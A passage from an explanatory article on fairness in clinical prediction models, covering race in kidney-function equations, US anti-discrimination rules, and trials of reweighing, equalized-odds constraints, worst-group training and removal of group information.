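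That gain is small because the patients are close to the threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good. In 2025, Coots and colleagues studied the size of the gain for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Predictions without race were substantially miscalibrated across racial groups, but at least 95 percent of people would have received the same decision whether or not the model used race, and most of the rest had little to gain. The benefit may be larger when treatment is scarce and doctors have to rank patients. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to include race, but the benefit to patients can be much smaller than the improvement in calibration suggests.

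Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made the best-known case against race corrections in 2020, warning that they can steer care away from patients who already get less of it. Suriyakumar and colleagues recount that the three urged doctors to check whether each correction rests on robust evidence. One of the cases behind this concern is the calculator for births after a caesarean, which gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that race can act as a "smoke screen", because attributing a difference in health to something nobody can change draws attention away from causes such as income or access to care.

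The two sides disagree more about the data than about statistics. The accuracy argument for using group membership depends on the model predicting the right outcome and on the difference between groups persisting. It holds up well for colorectal cancer, where Zink and colleagues had reliable outcomes and found that race improved calibration. It fails for the cost of care because cost was the wrong outcome to predict, even if adding race would have made the predictions more precise. The objections are strongest where race stands in for something that a hospital could measure directly.

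Recent guidance takes a position between the two. In *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) advise including race only if it makes a model fairer and the developers understand what it represents. They also warn that discarding race can do more harm, and recommend that developers first ask whether social factors can replace or supplement it. In one study they cite, predictions of death in hospital improved for Black patients after the model included social factors such as income, education and language. Were and colleagues prefer a single model for all groups, and would consider separate models by race only if the single model performs unacceptably for some groups. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify a threshold for "unacceptable" or how many patients a separate model needs.

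A widely used formula for kidney function once included race but later dropped it. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter. In the studies behind the standard 2009 equation, Black participants had better measured kidney function on average than others of the same age, sex and creatinine level. The equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, which could delay their care. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute. A blood test that gave an estimate of 18 for a White patient gave 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex, who did not yet qualify.

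The same research collaboration published an equation without race in 2021 and compared both with direct measurements. The median errors, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size, were:

| | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is a pooled model, and it errs in opposite directions for the two groups, as the theory predicts. The difference between the groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 with the old equation to 7.5 with the new one. The old equation was also inaccurate for Black patients, making them look healthier than they were. The new one makes them look sicker, which speeds up referral but can also lead to lower doses of some drugs. Which error is worse is a medical question and can't be decided from the size of the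 gap.

Adding another blood marker, cystatin C, can avoid this choice. Equations that use cystatin C and creatinine but not race were more accurate than equations that use either marker alone, and had smaller differences in error between the groups. As with the pack-year rule for lung screening, a more informative feature partly replaced race.

### Where US law stands

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include software and, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, paper tools such as triage flowcharts. Hospitals that use these tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination, according to The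 Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The rule does not outright forbid using race as an input.

This part of the rule is still in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The provision on decision support tools is not among the affected provisions listed in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), which confirms that the others remain in force.

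A different change may weaken the rule in practice. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the immediate end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the regulations previously covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose.

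It does not amend the rule on decision support tools, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS could also read that ban more narrowly. A pooled model that misses more Black patients than White ones has an unequal effect that no one intended, while a group-aware model explicitly uses race to treat patients differently. If the law prohibited only intentional discrimination, the group-aware model would probably carry the greater legal risk, even if it made fewer errors in every group.

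## Trials of rebalancing, equal-error constraints and worst-case training

Developers can also try to narrow an error gap without modelling how risks differ between groups. They can give some patients more weight in training, penalise unequal errors, adjust scores or thresholds afterwards, or stop the model from recognising groups at all. These remedies leave conditional shift in the data, and they act on different causes of the gap:

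| Remedy | What it changes | Cause it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling or reweighting by group | Each group's share of the training data | Representation |
| Reweighing by group and outcome | Each group's apparent prevalence in training | Prevalence |
| Equalized odds constraint | The error rates themselves | None in particular |
| Group thresholds | The score at which doctors act | None in particular |
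| Recalibration by group | The risk that a given score stands for | Prevalence and average misfit |
| Training for the worst-off group | The weight of the group with the highest error | Representation |
| Removing group information | What the model can infer about a patient's group | False links between group and outcome |

### Rebalancing the training data

Resampling draws patients from a small group more often, and reweighting counts each of them more than once. Both move a pooled model's predictions towards that group's risks, so the model fits the minority better and the majority somewhat worse. But rebalancing adds no information about the minority, because it reuses the same patients. If developers balance the groups by discarding patients, as in the MIMIC-IV study, they lose information.

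A method called reweighing also takes the outcome into account. It gives each patient in group $a$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid A=a)},$$

which makes the outcome appear equally common in every group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested this on 366,825 records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The models predicted who would drop out early, and they used race as an input. Black patients dropped out in 60 percent of their treatment episodes and White patients in 53 percent. With reweighing, an episode counts 0.90 times if a Black patient dropped out and 1.15 times if a Black patient did not, so that both groups appear to have the overall dropout rate of 54 percent.

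Before reweighing, the false positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients in all four types of model. Afterwards the gap was 1 to 5 points. A 7-point difference in dropout probably produced such a large initial gap because the models predicted dropout poorly (their AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.69), so most scores were close together and a small shift moved many patients across the threshold.

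The reweighed models learned from data in which Black patients' dropout rate was about 6 points lower than it really was, so they probably underestimated these patients' risk. With reweighing, the gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients grew in two of the four types of model, for example from 4.4 to 7.4 points in the neural network.

Equalising prevalence makes more sense when the recorded difference in prevalence is false. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of postpartum depression among people with Medicaid, in which reweighing reduced the bias between Black and White patients' risk scores more than leaving out race did. If doctors miss more cases of depression in one group, reweighing could bring the training data closer to the truth, but researchers can't tell from the records alone whether it does.

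### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

Equalized odds can force a model to give wrong risks when prevalence differs. Suppose that a test is positive in 80 percent of people who will have a heart attack and 20 percent of those who won't, in both of two equally large groups. The risks are then:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 10% |
| True risk after a negative test | 1% | 3% |
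| True risk after a positive test | 17% | 31% |
| Pooled model's prediction after a positive test | 24% | 24% |

If doctors treat people with a risk of at least 7.5 percent, a model that predicts the true risks flags everyone with a positive test. Its sensitivity and specificity are then 80 percent in both groups, so its error rates are equal. At a threshold of 20 percent, the same model flags no one in group 1, so its sensitivity there is zero.

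Using the pooled model's score of 24 percent restores equal error rates, but doctors then treat people in group 1 whose true risk is 17 percent, which in effect lowers the treatment threshold for that group. A threshold of 20 percent implies that the benefit of one necessary treatment equals the harm of four unnecessary ones. Among 1,000 people in group 1, the doctors give 40 necessary treatments and 190 unnecessary ones, a net loss equivalent to 7.5 necessary treatments. Treating no one would also equalise the error rates, but group 2 would lose the equivalent of 35 necessary treatments per 1,000 people.

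Bayes' rule shows that the conflict is general. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, then

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,a)}{P(Y=0\mid s,a)} = \frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}.$$

When error rates must be equal at every threshold, a given score $s$ has the same likelihood ratio in both groups. Because the prior odds differ, a score strictly between 0 and 1 can equal the true risk in at most one group. A calibrated model can still have equal error rates at a single threshold, as it does here at 7.5 percent.

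### A test on heart disease risk

Researchers tested recalibration by group and an equalized odds constraint on models of the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. US guidelines recommend that people consider a statin if their risk is above 7.5 percent, and a high-intensity statin if it is above 20 percent. The data came from 25,619 people in six cohort studies, grouped as Black women, other women, Black men and other men. The ordinary model was a logistic regression with race, sex and interaction terms. To recalibrate it, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each group that mapped the model's scores to observed risks. For equalized odds, they trained a model with a penalty on differences between groups in error rates at the 7.5 and 20 percent thresholds.

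The published calibration errors imply the following actual risks for people with scores right at the thresholds:

| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Spread of the calibration error between groups, at 20% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

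Recalibration improved calibration at the 7.5 percent threshold in every group but widened the differences in error rates. The standard deviation of the four false negative rates at that threshold rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at error rates would have concluded that recalibration made the model less fair, even though more people got the treatment that the guidelines recommend for their risk.

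At 20 percent, recalibration helped on average but worsened calibration in some groups. For Black men, the model went from overestimating risk by 3.3 points to underestimating it by 7.1. The researchers had set aside only 2,562 people for recalibration, few of them at high risk, so the curves were probably imprecise for high-risk people.

The equalized odds model brought error rates closer together. The standard deviation of the false positive rates at the 7.5 percent threshold fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But people with a predicted risk of 20 percent had an actual risk of about 44 percent, so many who should have considered high-intensity treatment were below the threshold for it. AUROC barely changed (0.822 against 0.827) and would not have revealed that the model underestimated risk.

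Prevalence only partly explains this result. The overall calibration error at 20 percent grew far more than the spread between groups, so most of the distortion was common to all four groups. It probably came from how the penalty reshaped the scores around the thresholds. A better method might reduce this distortion, but it could not remove the conflict described by Bayes' rule.

### Equal error rates as a goal in their own right

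There is still a serious argument for equal error rates, which is that a patient who will drop out of treatment should have the same chance of getting help whatever their group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* focuses on error rates because a missed patient loses the chance of early support and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary monitoring. Calibration does not guarantee that patients have an equal chance of getting help. A score that assigns every member of a group the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated, but if that average is below the threshold, doctors will miss every case in the group.

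Critics reply that a model can reach equal error rates by doing worse for the better-served group, which they call levelling down. In the 90/60 example, changing the thresholds cannot make the test more informative for group 2. A hospital could equalise sensitivity and specificity by reversing the decision for a random 37.5 percent of patients in group 1. This would lower both measures in group 1 to 60 percent, the same as in group 2, without helping anyone in group 2.

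Methods that equalize errors between groups can do so partly by making predictions worse for one or both groups. In the opioid data, separate thresholds for Black and White patients cut the gap in false positive rates to between 0.6 and 3.1 points in three of the four types of model. They often did so by raising the rate for White patients, and in some cases the rate rose for both groups. *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction* adjusted thresholds to identify people at risk more equally. Sensitivity rose in every sociodemographic group, but specificity and accuracy fell. The method required an accuracy of only 50 percent, the level expected from random guessing.

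Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) provide the broadest evidence on health records in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used Stanford hospital records of 198,644 patients, insurance claims for about 8 million patients and intensive care records of 26,170 patients. In 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient grouping, they trained neural networks with penalties for differences in predictions between groups. Some penalties compared all patients, while others compared only patients with the same outcome.

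The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted, but they made predictions worse within nearly every group. One strong penalty, meant to equalise the scores of women and men who returned to hospital within 30 days, instead raised the measured difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Before any penalty, the AUROC for predicting these returns ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients in the "Other" category, although average predictions were within 1 percentage point of the actual rates in every group. The groups therefore differed mostly in how well the model could rank patients by risk, and a penalty adds nothing that would help it rank Black patients better.

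*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews a later study by the same team, which found that adding fairness terms to training typically brought no greater net benefit and recommended adjusting thresholds instead. On tabular data more generally, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found a zero-sum pattern in which gains for one group meant losses for another. It also investigates whether applying the remedy only to the disadvantaged group avoids this.

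*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes instead to raise the net benefit of the group that benefits least. If there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it, a hospital can use the best model for each group without making any group worse off. If treatment is scarce, the treatment threshold has to be above the medically best one for at least some patients. The hospital can then keep the threshold closer to the medically best value for the worst-served group, though this lowers the total benefit somewhat.

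This goal avoids levelling down and still addresses the main concern behind equal error rates. A large gap in missed cases remains a good reason to investigate a model, but closing it is a poor training target because a developer can do so without detecting any more cases in the group where the model misses more.

### Training for the worst-off group

Some methods build concern for the worst-served group into training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

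$$\min_f \; \max_a \; E\left[\text{loss}(f(X),Y)\mid A=a\right].$$

In practice, the algorithm repeatedly measures each group's error and gives more weight to the group with the largest.

In the 90/60 example, an ordinary pooled model has Brier scores of 0.1125 in group 1 and 0.2625 in group 2. Worst-group training gives all the weight to group 2, so the model predicts that group's true risks of 60 and 40 percent. Group 2's score falls to 0.24, the best possible with this test, while group 1's rises to 0.18. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06, but three-quarters of that reduction comes from worse predictions for group 1. A group-aware model would reach the same score in group 2 without harming group 1.

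Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested worst-group training on health records. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths among 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two intensive care databases. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. For each of the 15 combinations of task and grouping, they compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, five versions of worst-group training, and choosing the final model by its performance in the worst group.

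With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training in any group. When predicting deaths at Stanford, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for patients under 45. Worst-group training improved calibration only for patients aged 75 and over. When applied to age groups, it generally lowered AUROC and worsened calibration, especially for younger patients. No method improved predictions of return to hospital. With so many comparisons, a few apparent improvements could be due to chance.

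The results may be poor partly because the ordinary Stanford models already had age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs. A flexible network trained on many patients can learn different risks for each group, so reweighting has little misfit to correct. The study is therefore weaker evidence about pooled models, which worst-group training has more room to improve. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues add that large datasets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with smaller datasets or simpler models.

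Differences in prevalence can also cause worst-group training to put the extra weight on the wrong group. At Stanford, 4.1 percent of patients aged 75 and over died in hospital, compared with 0.6 percent of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave everyone in each group its average risk would have a log loss of about 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Worst-group training would then concentrate on the older patients even if the model fitted them perfectly. The version that adjusted the loss for prevalence harmed performance less than the others in the age comparison, but it still didn't generally improve performance.

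Recent studies mostly confirm these results. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared methods on seven image datasets, two of them for detecting malignant skin conditions. They tested whether a method could narrow the gap in accuracy between groups without making any group worse off than under ordinary training. Most methods designed for fairness did not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary model. Training on altered copies of the images improved results more reliably. The choice of optimiser and learning rate also affected the gaps, so a remedy can look effective merely because the ordinary model was badly tuned.

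Worst-group training also depends on choosing the right groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared more often in one sex's X-rays than in the other's, and that the model used these objects as clues to disease. The gap disappeared when the test data were balanced for these objects.

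Alloula and colleagues recreated this problem in four datasets and trained 306 models with different groupings. Some groupings led to much better results than ordinary training, while others led to worse results. An error gap between women and men is therefore not enough reason to reweight patients by sex.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is the one partial exception to the negative results. It applied worst-group training to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data that makes predictions by comparing a new case with labelled examples. In a simulation where two small groups each made up 5 percent of the examples, the model typically gave only 23 percent of its weight to examples from the same small group as the case it was predicting. Worst-group training raised this to 56 percent.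 It also improved average worst-group accuracy on five general benchmarks.

This is consistent with the theory, because the original model's reliance on the wrong group's examples is a kind of misfit. The method is designed for cases where a group is rarer in the training data than among the people the model will be used on. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues instead tested their models on patients from the same databases they trained on, with the same mix of groups. A hospital that adopts a model from a region with very different patients may therefore benefit more from the method than one that trains a model on its own records.

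*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 35 studies published up to November 2022, found that 85 percent reported an effective reduction in bias. This appears to contradict the negative findings, but the review covers a wide range of remedies, including replacing cost with a better measure of illness. All the studies judged success by group fairness measures, which can improve even when predictions get worse for everyone. None tested a remedy in real clinical use.

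### Removing group information

A neural network converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, before it makes a prediction. Developers can train the network so that these numbers contain as little information as possible about the patient's group. If they contain none, the model's scores have the same distribution in every group, so it flags the same share of patients in each.

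Requiring a model to flag the same share of each group can create errors where there were none. Suppose that 10 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 have a disease, and that a model classifies everyone correctly. If the model must flag 25 percent of each group, it has to flag 15 healthy people per 100 in group 1 and miss 15 sick people per 100 in group 2. The false positive rate rises from zero to 17 percent in group 1, and sensitivity falls from 100 to 62.5 percent in group 2. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a similar example in which treating equal shares of two groups can leave both worse off. More patients in one group suffer side effects that outweigh the benefit, while patients in the other miss a treatment that would have helped.

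Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two versions of the remedy. The stricter one gives the representation the same distribution in all groups. The other requires this only among patients with the same outcome, which implies equalized odds and allows prevalence to differ. They tested both on chest X-rays, for fluid in the lungs and for an enlarged heart. To make prevalence differ, they removed half of the women who had the finding. The gaps between women and men were:

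| | Fluid: error rates | Fluid: calibration | Enlarged heart: error rates | Enlarged heart: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Same distribution in all patients | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Same distribution at the same outcome | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both versions narrowed the gap in error rates but widened the gap in calibration. A calibration gap of 0.10 could mean that the average prediction is 5 percentage points too high for women and 5 points too low for men. AUROC fell by only 0.01, so a developer who checked only AUROC and error rates would have considered the remedy a success.

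The stricter version did more harm on five datasets on subjects such as income, credit and crime, widening the gap in error rates in four of them. In a Dutch dataset, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The effect on X-rays may have been milder because the method left some group information in place. The AUROC for predicting sex from the representation fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64, still above chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits for the same reason, since partial removal can discourage a model from relying too heavily on group membership.

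The version that compares patients with the same outcome has another drawback when the disease is more severe in one group. It has to represent mild cases in one group and severe cases in the other similarly, which hides a difference that doctors need to know about. That difference in severity is a form of presentation shift, so the remedy can remove information that a model would need to handle conditional shift well.

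The theory predicts that removing group information can help only if its link with the outcome is an artefact of the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) use this prediction in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* to explain why such methods consistently did worse than ordinary training or other remedies in four earlier benchmarks. A hospital that suspects false labels in one group would therefore need evidence about those labels before expecting this remedy to help.

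### More patients or better features

Because the other methods helped so little, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem. More patients reduce the error caused by scarce data, while better features reduce the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

In group 2 of the 90/60 example, the best possible Brier score is 0.24. If a hospital has to estimate the risk after each test result from 50 patients, the expected score rises by 0.24/50, or about 0.005. Doubling the number of patients halves this increase to about 0.002, but even unlimited data would leave the score at 0.24.

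Now suppose that the hospital adds a second test, which is right for 90 percent of patients in both groups and whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. With unlimited data and a group-aware model, the Brier scores are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 |
| Both tests | 0.055 | 0.089 | 0.034 |

The gap shrinks by more than three-quarters, and both groups get better predictions. None of the weights, penalties or thresholds could do this, because they use only the information already in the record.

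Adding patients can help much more when a model has many features and the group is small. With 50 deaths and 67 predictors, as in the eICU interaction tests, the estimated risks may be so imprecise that recruiting more patients is the best first step. Hospitals can also pool their data or start from a model trained on a larger population. But adding patients in the same proportions doesn't correct the misfit of a pooled model, and if their labels have the same faults, the estimated risks become more precise but remain wrong.

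A hospital can get some idea of which remedy it needs by checking, as Chen and colleagues did, how a group's error changes as the training set grows. If the error of a group-aware model is still falling, more patients should help. If it has levelled off, better features are more promising, provided the model is flexible enough to fit the group's risks. The hospital needs the extra patients only for training, but it would have to collect a new feature from every patient for whom it wants a prediction.
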